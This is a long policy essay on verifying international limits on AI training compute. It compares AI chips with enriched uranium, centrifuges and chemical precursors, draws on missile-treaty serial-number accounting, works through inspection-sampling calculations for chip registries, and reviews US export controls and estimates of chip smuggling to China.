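AI chips are reusable, like centrifuges, but people who propose accounting for chips usually compare them to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It also compares chips to chemical precursors, another physical input that governments track and withhold to keep weapons out of the wrong hands.

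### The case for the comparison

Their argument starts from the importance of computation to AI. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to create a model and its scores on standard tests, and compare this to the way the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) likens the training run itself to uranium enrichment. Both are long, costly processes that depend on an input few can produce, and the product of either may be harmless or dangerous. Belfield proposes a treaty modelled on the NPT, under which members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that accept international safeguards on AI. Few companies would have to cooperate, because many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, compared with six to 59 for each type of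 dual-use equipment that the main nuclear export group controls.

How well the comparison works depends on the purpose of the accounting. Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. The reusability of chips hardly matters for that purpose, because a group with no chips cannot train AI models however long it waits. A limit between two great powers that each own many chips is harder to account for, because it depends on how they use those chips year after year.

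In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon (2026) observe that AI writers move freely between two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian programme stays civilian. Arms-control verification checks that rival states keep to negotiated limits, such as a number of missiles. A cap on American and Chinese chips would fall under arms-control verification, but the uranium comparison brings in methods that the IAEA designed for safeguards. Panda and McKeon add that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones.

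### The objections

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Governments can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but AI has no input they can withhold in the same way. Even a crude nuclear weapon immediately changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

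The second reason is weaker than it looks. Natural uranium is not especially hard to get. Iraq, for example, extracted some from phosphate ore while making fertiliser. Enriched uranium is scarce largely because few countries have the machines to produce it, and chips are the equivalent machines in AI. The article argues more convincingly that control over chips may not last, citing large-scale smuggling to China and predicting that Chinese companies will catch up in time. Belfield thinks the supply chain will stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, because companies spent decades and trillions of dollars building it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports assessments of Chinese chipmaking that range from generations behind to close to parity with recent Western designs. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long governments could keep a nearly complete account of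 chips.

The same paper accepts that chips and nuclear material have real similarities but lists four limits. Chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up. The IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects, and an AI agency would have the same weakness. Nuclear institutions took decades to build, and AI is developing faster. Anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it.

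*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology overlook many of the comparison's uses. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, see which policies failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

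This suggests the comparison has some value, but it does not settle whether a particular accounting rule would work for chips. Baker is optimistic about verification as a whole, and argues that with certain preparations governments could reduce its difficulties to a level they have managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations they need depend on how chips differ from uranium and chemical precursors.

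### Wear and obsolescence

Uranium in a vault barely changes in a human lifetime, whereas Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. That figure covers both chips that break and chips that newer models make uneconomic.

Breakdowns alone would do little to limit training. If 10% of a fleet of 10,000 chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the fleet would still supply about 78% of the chip-days over five years that it would have supplied without failures. At the speed and utilisation used in the earlier examples, that is enough for four complete runs of 10²⁶ FLOP instead of six. The 10% failure rate is an assumption, and fairly pessimistic if owners look after their chips.

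Obsolescence matters more. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months, so a company cut off from new chips soon falls behind. In this respect, chips give exporters more leverage than uranium does, because a state that already has enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb does not need newer material.

That leverage works much better on a state that wants to compete with the best AI in the world than on one that wants to exceed a fixed limit. A six-year-old chip performs as many operations a day as it did when new, and its owner can keep using it as long as they pay for the electricity.

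Old chips therefore remain an accounting problem long after they lose their commercial value. Hendrycks and his colleagues want inspectors to verify that owners have decommissioned the chips they declare broken or obsolete, so that nobody secretly resells them. Uranium can leave safeguards once it is practicably irrecoverable. By the same standard, a chip should stay in the account as long as it works, whatever its resale value.

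### Many lawful uses

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, and that AI has none. They point out that power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, but the same AI system that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Some countries reprocess used fuel to make new fuel for power reactors, so it is wrong to say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less clear than that claim suggests. Even so, an inspector at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is. If the plant has declared 4% enrichment and a sample shows 60%, something is wrong. No comparable measurement of a chip would reveal what it is being used for.

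AI chips also do an enormous amount of lawful work. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days at 40% utilisation, so a forbidden run of that size could go unnoticed among the company's ordinary work. Iraq's hospitals, by contrast, used so little growth medium that the excess imports stood out.

Like rules for AI chips, the Chemical Weapons Convention has to allow a great deal of lawful use, so chips are closer to precursors than to uranium in this respect. Buyers of a precursor can each stay below the level at which they must declare their sites, and a developer can similarly stay below a compute threshold by dividing a large training run into small jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation in which a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP becomes 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

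A tonne of thiodiglycol can react only once, while an AI chip can be used repeatedly. The chemical industry's nearest equivalent to an AI chip is the reaction vessel, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does not limit the number of ordinary reaction vessels.

### Sixteen million chips

Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so an account could leave out the chips in phones, cars and nearly all personal computers.

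If a treaty set its significant quantity at roughly 7,900 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running at the end of 2025 would amount to about 2,000 significant quantities. A 1% error in the count would be 160,000 chips, or 20 significant quantities. At a plutonium plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a 1% error is ten significant quantities.

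Chips have one advantage here because they are whole objects with serial numbers. A well-run data centre, like a reactor with intact fuel, should therefore have nothing unaccounted for. Errors in a chip account would come mainly from unrecorded chips. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million H100 equivalents to a particular company that owned them, which amounts to about 570 of these hypothetical significant quantities. An inspector would first have to find the owners, though many are surely ordinary businesses.

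The total is also growing. Belfield cites a projection that by 2030 a single training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and tens of millions of H100 equivalents. All the chips running at the end of 2025 would have needed about a year to complete that run. An inspector who spent two years compiling a world inventory would therefore have to count many chips made after the work began.

### Why a chip is more like a centrifuge

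Training changes a set of numbers, the model's weights, much as enrichment changes uranium. Chips carry out the training and centrifuges carry out the enrichment, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and the computation performed to separative work.

AI chips are better compared with the centrifuges that enrich uranium than with uranium itself. A count of chips or centrifuges means little without their type, and the total work they do rises for as long as they run.

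A finished AI model gives chips a head start, much as a stock of low-enriched uranium did for Iran's centrifuges. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model through further training, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A thousand chips would need almost eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but could fine-tune the resulting model in less than a month.

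Fine-tuning cannot turn any model into any other, so developers cannot always save work by starting from an existing model. When they can, inspectors have less to control than they did in Iran, where the 2015 deal could cap the stock of low-enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero note that many models one generation behind the best are free to download, and a developer can build on one without using it up.

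The most serious difference between AI chips and centrifuges is in their inputs. A centrifuge needs uranium, which inspectors in Iran could weigh and compare with the declared number of centrifuges.

Chips need electricity and data. Electricity consumption shows roughly how heavily a data centre is being used, but not whether it is training AI or modelling the climate, and none of the electricity remains in the model for an inspector to measure later. Data is not used up, so a developer can train on the same text a hundred times.

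An inspector who weighs enriched uranium and measures its enrichment learns something about how much work the centrifuges did, but the size of a trained AI model's file reveals only how many numbers it contains. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If Meta had trained it on twice as much text, the computation would have doubled and the file would have been the same size.

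| | Enriched uranium | Chemical precursor | Centrifuge | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After making one product | In the weapon, but recoverable | Converted into another chemical | Free to make more | Free to make more |
| Lawful uses | Mainly reactor fuel and research | Often many industrial products | Mainly enriching uranium | Most kinds of large-scale computing |
| Other evidence to check the count against | Shipments, receipts and isotopes | Trade figures and factory yields | Weight and enrichment of the uranium | Electricity use and computing records |
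| What a complete count limits | Weapons that can exist at one time | Total agent that can be made | Speed of enrichment | Speed of computation |

Centrifuges also have few uses besides enriching uranium, and inspectors in Iran had to count only about 20,000 of them, while AI chips number in the millions. The fermenters that UNSCOM tagged in Iraq are closer to AI chips in their range of uses.

### No fixed significant quantity

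The IAEA can set its significant quantity at 25 kg of uranium-235 because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. Better bomb design can reduce the amount needed, but only to a limit. The Prague research centre PRCP (2024) concluded that a significant quantity of computation "will always be a moving target" because it depends on improvements in algorithms. Developers keep finding better ways to design networks, choose training data and organise the work, so the same ability takes less computation.

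If the calculation needed for a given capability halves every d years, then after t years it is:

H(t) = H₀ / 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the amount of computation needed at the start. The table assumes H₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP and shows how many chips could finish the job within a year at two illustrative rates of progress.

| Years after the treaty | Chips needed if H halves every two years | Chips needed if H halves every year |
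|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 5,600 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 990 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 250 |

A cap of 7,000 chips would at first keep a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from finishing in less than about fourteen months. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, an owner could reach the same capability in about seven months after waiting one year, or three and a half months after waiting two, without buying more chips or breaking any rules.

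Progress that reduces the computing each run requires also makes the maximum number of runs grow faster over time. If the requirement stays fixed, 10,000 chips can complete six runs in five years. If it halves every two years, they can complete the equivalent of about 17, and if it halves every year, about 56. Wear, by comparison, changed the total by one or two runs.

A treaty could lower its threshold each year to keep up, but governments have mostly wanted to raise thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Developers' largest training runs have been doubling in size about every six months, and Erben and her colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to examine only the few largest models. A treaty meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would need to lower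 its threshold over time, and each reduction would cover more universities and ordinary companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that a threshold low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt much harmless research and business.

A model can often solve harder problems by doing more computation while answering, but a threshold for training computation doesn't count that work. A developer can also train a large model in secret and, without releasing it, use its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. The secret training run would still violate a treaty that covered all training, but an inspector who examined only the model on sale would find no violation.

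The third objection in AI Frontiers also applies here. The IAEA's unit is meaningful because having one bomb is so different from having none. AI capability increases gradually, so even if algorithms stopped improving, negotiators would have to choose a threshold with no obvious place to set it. According to the article, this could change if a future superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, gave its creator a lasting advantage. No one knows how much computation that would take.

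### A product that anyone can copy

A second nuclear weapon takes about as much material as the first, but anyone who has a trained AI model's files can copy them without training the model again. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B fit on an ordinary storage drive and take hours at most to copy, while a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chip accounting can therefore help limit how many models developers train, but not how many people obtain copies.

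Like model weights, bomb designs are information, and spies have stolen them. A stolen design is of little use without fissile material, so controls on uranium still work after a theft. But whoever obtains a model's weights already has the result of the computation that chip accounting was meant to control. Panda and Christopher LaRoche, quoted in Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), argue that the nuclear world has no real counterpart to the public release of such a capability. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a released model's safety restrictions by fine-tuning it.

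Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that counting chips is not sufficient, so their plan pairs control of chips with much stronger protection of weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that theft of the biggest models may be somewhat easier to notice because they can reach terabytes in size. That might help a company guard its own network, but it would not help once the company has published a model or a thief has got away with a copy.

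Copies still need chips to run, and here the uranium comparison works better than it does for training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per number takes at least 11 of them. Ten thousand chips could hold about 900 copies at once. If each copy occupies c chips, n copies are running and S chips are free, then:

S + n·c = N

This equation has the same form as the one for uranium in storage and in warheads. Shutting down a copy frees its chips, much as dismantling a warhead frees its uranium, and the total does not change. The limit on copies is looser than the one on warheads, because compression can reduce c and one copy can serve many users at once, but it does not rise with time.

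A cap on chips could restrain a state that wanted to run millions of AI systems at once, but it would do much less against a threat that requires only one. For example, a terrorist who wanted a model's help with a neurotoxin could run the model on 11 chips, or rent that many for a few hours.

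## Serial-number accounts, from missile treaties to AI chip registries

From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) counted each other's missiles under three treaties. Missiles, like AI chips, are durable and leave the factory as separate objects that can be numbered. Baker finds no known major failures in the treaties' verification system and has worked out how inspectors could apply similar methods to chips.

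### Three missile treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the first declarations in 1988 and could later return at short notice. They also watched crews destroy the missiles. By mid-May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, a total of 2,692.

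Either side could have kept making banned missiles, so each could also post up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. American inspectors watched the gate of the Votkinsk factory in Russia, which had built the SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Utah, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US defence agency that ran the American inspections.

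START I, which the two governments signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles instead of banning them. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also required a unique identifier on every long-range missile built for a mobile launcher. The State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines the identifier as a production number that the owner applies with its own technology. The owner could not change the number once it was on a new missile. The rule covered only mobile missiles, probably because satellites can see a silo and it stays in place, while an owner could drive one mobile missile between two bases and have inspectors count it twice.

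Before a new mobile missile left Votkinsk, the Russians told the American monitors its identifier, which the monitors recorded. The monitors could measure every departing vehicle and look inside any large enough to hold a missile. Under the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, they were to confirm that the declared missiles left the plant and that no others did.

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, put an identifier on every long-range missile and heavy bomber and listed them all in a shared database. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, sets out the three limits:

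| What New START counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 |

Under New START, a missile entered the account when it first left the factory. The treaty put no permanent monitors there, but the owner had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile came out, which helped the other side follow it by satellite. If a crew took a missile out of its launcher, even for maintenance, the owner had to report it within five days. A missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between declared sites. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that the two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications and each had carried out 18 inspections in 2011, the most the treaty allowed.

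At a missile base, inspectors could check the identifiers against the database. They could also choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to protect secrets.

A missile left the account only when it could no longer work as a missile. The owner could disable a solid-fuelled missile by blowing up the first-stage motor; by burning out the propellant, then cutting the casing in two or making a hole in it at least a metre wide; or by washing out the propellant, then crushing or cutting the casing. Inspectors could visit an intact or cut casing for 30 days, and the owner usually had to leave it in the open for 60 days so that satellites could see it.

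### Why the count was enough

A missile is a weapon, not a machine for making weapons. Having even one banned missile after the deadline violated the INF Treaty, and having more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers violated New START. Inspectors did not need to know how a missile had been used the year before. Keeping 700 missiles for five years does not produce more missiles, but 10,000 chips can complete six large training runs in that time.

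The New START limits did not cover spare missiles in storage, although the owner had to declare and number them. A country that built many spares would still have had few extra places from which to fire them, because the treaty limited it to 800 launchers.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but its inspections had stopped years earlier. The US State Department (2025) reported that Russia had not allowed inspections since 2022 and had withheld notifications and data since announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The United States then withheld its own, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (February 2026) noted that no binding limits on the two arsenals remained and that the governments were not negotiating new ones.

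A new missile treaty could begin with new declarations and a new count. Either side could have built and hidden missiles since 2023, but if the count were complete, inspectors could use it to check whether each country was within its limit. After the same three-year gap, inspectors could not use a complete count of chips to find out what training had been run in the meantime.

Even for missiles, the count covered only what the owner declared. Russia developed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and Baker reports that the United States accused it of doing so about five years after development began. He still considers this a monitoring success, because the United States probably found the missile before it gave Russia a substantial advantage. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100. But the discovery depended on intelligence, because the secret missile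 was not listed in any database.

### Following a chip from the factory

In an appendix to his 2023 study, Baker imagines a treaty that requires an identifier on every advanced AI chip. States would report where each chip was, and could keep chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them. He offers this as evidence that such an account is feasible, not as a policy recommendation. He says it would help verify an AI agreement but would not be sufficient.

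A chip factory could make more chips than it reports. Monitors at the gate would help less than they did at Votkinsk. There, they could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but a chip fits in a briefcase. Baker therefore also suggests instruments on the chipmaking machines and checks on the factory's purchases of materials. If a factory bought enough silicon for a million chips but declared 900,000, it might say that the other 10% were faulty, so inspectors would need to check its failure rate, much as they would check the yield of a chemical plant.

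A government might also hide chipmaking machines at a known factory or build a secret factory. Baker would have inspectors compare buildings with their plans, track sales by chip factories' suppliers, and demand access to suspicious sites. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make sufficiently advanced chips, but companies cut and package the silicon in many more places. Someone would have to sign for the shipment at each step, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. When the chip reached its buyer, its identifier would be listed in a directory under the buyer's name.

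At the data centre, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips, which could expose missing chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms and read some of their serial numbers, which could expose undeclared chips. To stop staff from moving undeclared chips during the visit, inspectors would watch the exits and search rooms that supposedly held no chips.

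An operator who could not show inspectors a chip might claim to have shipped it that morning. To address this, Baker proposes requiring each chip to stay at a site for a minimum period, so that inspectors would have time to find it before it moved again.

Baker counts at least five layers of checks against a large hidden stock of chips, and judges that some would detect an attempt at least 90% of the time. He bases this on the nuclear record, not on trials with chips. He also compares the workload with the IAEA's roughly 2,900 field inspections a year. He cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres in 2023, and only some of them held advanced AI chips, so visiting them all would have been manageable then. How many chips inspectors must examine at each site depends on what they are trying to detect.

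### Chips that the owner reports as scrap

The owner of a registered chip could report that it had been melted down and keep using it. If a company replaced 100,000 chips after five years, reported them all as destroyed and kept 8%, it would have 8,000 working chips that no longer appeared in the registry. At the 40% utilisation used in the earlier examples, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

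Inspectors who later drew serial numbers at random would never select chips falsely reported as destroyed, because the registry would no longer list them as active. Checking every remaining chip would not reveal them either, because the false figure would be in the removals, as it was for the company that overstated how much thiodiglycol it had consumed.

Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction and leave cameras at the site. They could not rely on the missile treaties' practice of leaving wreckage out for satellites, because chips are too small to see from space and melting destroys their serial numbers. Inspectors would have to read each chip's serial number before watching it go into the furnace. If the chip also held records of its past use, they would need to copy those first, because the furnace would destroy them.

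As an alternative, Baker mentions making owners store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete. An owner can easily show that stored chips are idle because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, AI chips need server racks, cooling and network equipment to run. Inspectors would still have to watch the stored chips for years. Iran's spare centrifuges also sat idle in a monitored hall, and became a reserve once the monitoring stopped. Waiting for the chips to become obsolete would also do little to enforce a fixed limit, since old chips still work.

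### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's 2023 proposal is an early design for inspections that would detect forbidden training as well as missing chips. An inspector would pick chips at random and either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site. The inspector would check that each chip's serial number matched and that nobody had tampered with the chip, and would examine the log of its past work.

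For the log, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally pause the chip and save a copy, called a snapshot, of the part of the AI model then in its memory. The firmware would put the snapshot in the owner's storage and keep a short digital fingerprint of it that the owner could not alter. It would take snapshots at random times so that the owner could not swap in a harmless model just before one.

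Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, because a large training run uses thousands and they need to find only one. Shavit's equation 1 gives the number to inspect in each period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
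| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | Chips that the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of an inspection period, in days | 30 |

The run needs H/a, or about 1.47 million chip-days, which is about 4,030 chips running for a year. A chip drawn at random therefore has a 4% chance of having taken part. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot after 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence.

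The chance of finding nothing in n inspections is 0.962ⁿ, which falls to 10% after about 59 inspections. Shavit rounds this to 60 a year, or about five a month. If the owner has 10 million chips, the same run uses only 0.04% of them, and inspectors must examine about 6,000 chips a year.

| Size of run, in FLOP | Chips needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
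|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, six inspectors could look for the example training run among 10 million chips, but a run the size of GPT-3's would take more than 2,400 inspectors, compared with the roughly 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

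These figures assume that the chips always work at full speed. At 40% utilisation a cheater would need two and a half times as many chips, and 23 inspections a year would be enough in the 100,000-chip example.

The 90% chance, however, applies only to runs that reach at least twice H. A snapshot from the first H of a run cannot prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped lawfully at that point. A treaty could compensate by setting H at half the size that worried its members, which would roughly double the number of inspections to 120.

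Cheaters could try to spread the run out, for example by using half as many chips for twice as long. Each inspection would then be less likely to find one of those chips, but inspectors would have twice as many chances. Shavit calculates that spreading the run out lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. If the owner finished the example run in one month, it would need 49,000 chips, and an inspector who examined five would have about a 96% chance of catching it.

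Several owners could cheat more effectively by each contributing a few chips. If a government ordered ten companies to split a run equally, an inspector who audited only one would see a tenth of it. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from all the world's chips. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025, so this would take about 9,600 inspections a year for the run in the example, if inspectors knew where all the chips were.

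### Why a chip's location is not enough

Without snapshots, f would be zero, and an inspection would have no chance of revealing a forbidden run. Inspectors could find all 100,000 chips in the right racks, with the right serial numbers, and learn nothing about what the chips had trained. Inspectors can verify a limit on missiles by counting them, but to verify a limit on training they also need evidence of each chip's past use.

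A chip could preserve this evidence better than Iraq's tagged fermenters did, because a snapshot's fingerprint would remain on the chip after training ended. Inspectors who returned after a gap might recover some of the history, provided the owner had left logging on and had not damaged the chip.

That condition is hard to guarantee, because inspectors see the chip for only minutes during the years its owner has it. Shavit accepts that a determined owner can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on the attack leaving physical damage that an inspector would notice. The fingerprint is also of little use without records of the training run that produced it. The owner would have to supply those records, and Shavit acknowledges that researchers had not found a secure and efficient way to check them.

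Shavit would also exempt a fraction of chips from logging, since nobody could reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the owner let them monitor. If a company with 100,000 chips exempted 10% of them for climate modelling, those 10,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten months.

### An account that stays open

A chip could be used in a forbidden training run at any time until it is destroyed. It therefore has to stay in the registry until inspectors have seen it destroyed, and inspections have to continue for as long as the chips exist. If inspectors checked 60 of 100,000 chips a year, any one chip would have about a 0.3% chance of being checked in five years. The inspections would deter large training runs but would be very unlikely to find a few missing chips.

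The number of inspections needed also grows with the number of chips. Suppose that every year the number of chips doubled and the computation needed for some dangerous ability halved. Each year, a forbidden run would use half as many chips out of a total twice as large, so inspectors would have to examine four times as many chips to have the same chance of detecting the run. If they started with 6,000 inspections a year, they would need about 385,000 a year after three years. Shavit expects the largest runs to remain easy to detect, but the runs that need monitoring may no longer be among the largest.

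### Chips from before the registry

Each side in the missile treaties could check the other's first declarations against years of satellite images. The first New START data exchange, due 45 days after the treaty took effect, covered weapons that both governments had long been tracking. A chip registry would begin with millions of chips that companies had already sold and resold, and Shavit warns that governments might be unable to locate many of them or add the necessary logging.

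Chips missing from the registry limit how small a run inspectors can detect. If 10,000 H100s were missing, inspectors could not verify a ban on runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, however carefully they sampled the registered chips. The longer the missing chips ran, the larger an undetected run could be.

If just 1% of the 4.5 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI could not trace stayed out of a registry, their owners could perform 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year with them. The gap might be much smaller, since most owners would probably register their chips if a law required it.

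Wear would lower this floor only slowly, and only if the registry recorded nearly every new chip and nobody added to the hidden stock by falsely reporting old chips as scrapped.

A registry would at least make unregistered chips easier to deal with legally. Once owners had to register their chips, possessing an undeclared one would itself be a violation, as possessing a banned missile was under the INF Treaty. An inspector who found 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse would not need to prove what the chips had been used for.

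### Proposals since 2025

Later proposals keep the serial numbers but change the order in which governments would introduce the checks. Belfield suggests starting with a registry of the most advanced chips, in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Governments could start the registry without waiting for new hardware. They would then add a formal chain of custody and random audits, and finally require security features on the chips themselves. But any chip sold before that last stage might lack the logging that Shavit's inspections depend on, and a longer delay would increase the number of such chips.

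To make the initial inventory easier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give its members 120 days to locate and list all their large groups of AI chips and bring them together in monitored sites. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could require further consolidation. It might, for example, require every site to be within 12 hours' travel for inspectors from an airport with scheduled international flights.

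Owners would also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, which should make undeclared chips harder to hide in a server room. The register would list the connections between chips as well as their serial numbers, because chips need fast connections to work together efficiently on a large run.

The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before any transfer. For a transfer abroad, both governments would have to coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body, similar to how the IAEA matches uranium shipments with receipts. The treaty would also prohibit destroying chips without oversight.

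The 120-day deadline is ambitious, because listing the equivalent of 16 million H100s in that time would mean recording more than 130,000 a day. Owners would have to do most of the counting, and inspectors could check only a sample. Consolidation would also strengthen the concern Iran raised about targeting, because a country's chips would all be at a few declared sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers registries of what chips do as well as where they are. In the simplest version, a data centre's operator would record each job's size, its project, the model involved, and whether the job was training or inference. Ideally the entries would account for all of every chip's time. An operator could still split one forbidden run into several entries that looked like separate lawful jobs, and inspectors who re-ran none of the work would probably miss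 it. A more detailed registry would contain a full record of each training run, which inspectors could test by repeating parts of the calculation.

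## US export controls and AI chips after sale

Chip registries are still proposals, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted who abroad may buy its most advanced AI chips. These export controls are unilateral trade rules. China never agreed to them, does not admit American inspectors to check them, and does not forbid its own companies from dealing in smuggled chips. Even so, the controls are the largest test so far of whether a government can control who gets a durable, mass-produced machine.

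### The rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, which cover advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. An exporter needs a licence to supply these to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the goods are going somewhere else. Shipments to several groups of countries also need a licence, whoever the buyer is.

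The limits have changed often. BIS tightened them in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 BIS also required a licence for the H20. It eased that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. The Trump administration has since relaxed the controls on a stronger chip, the H200, and put a 25% tariff on it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

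The latest rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat a customer's advanced chips as outside the controls. Diversion can begin at the factory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

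These rules mostly govern transactions. In material-balance terms, a licence records an addition to the buyer's stock, but nobody routinely measures the closing stock. BIS carries out some checks on buyers abroad, though Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

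In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in October 2026, Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is 466,000, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That study compares its results with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk.

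| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

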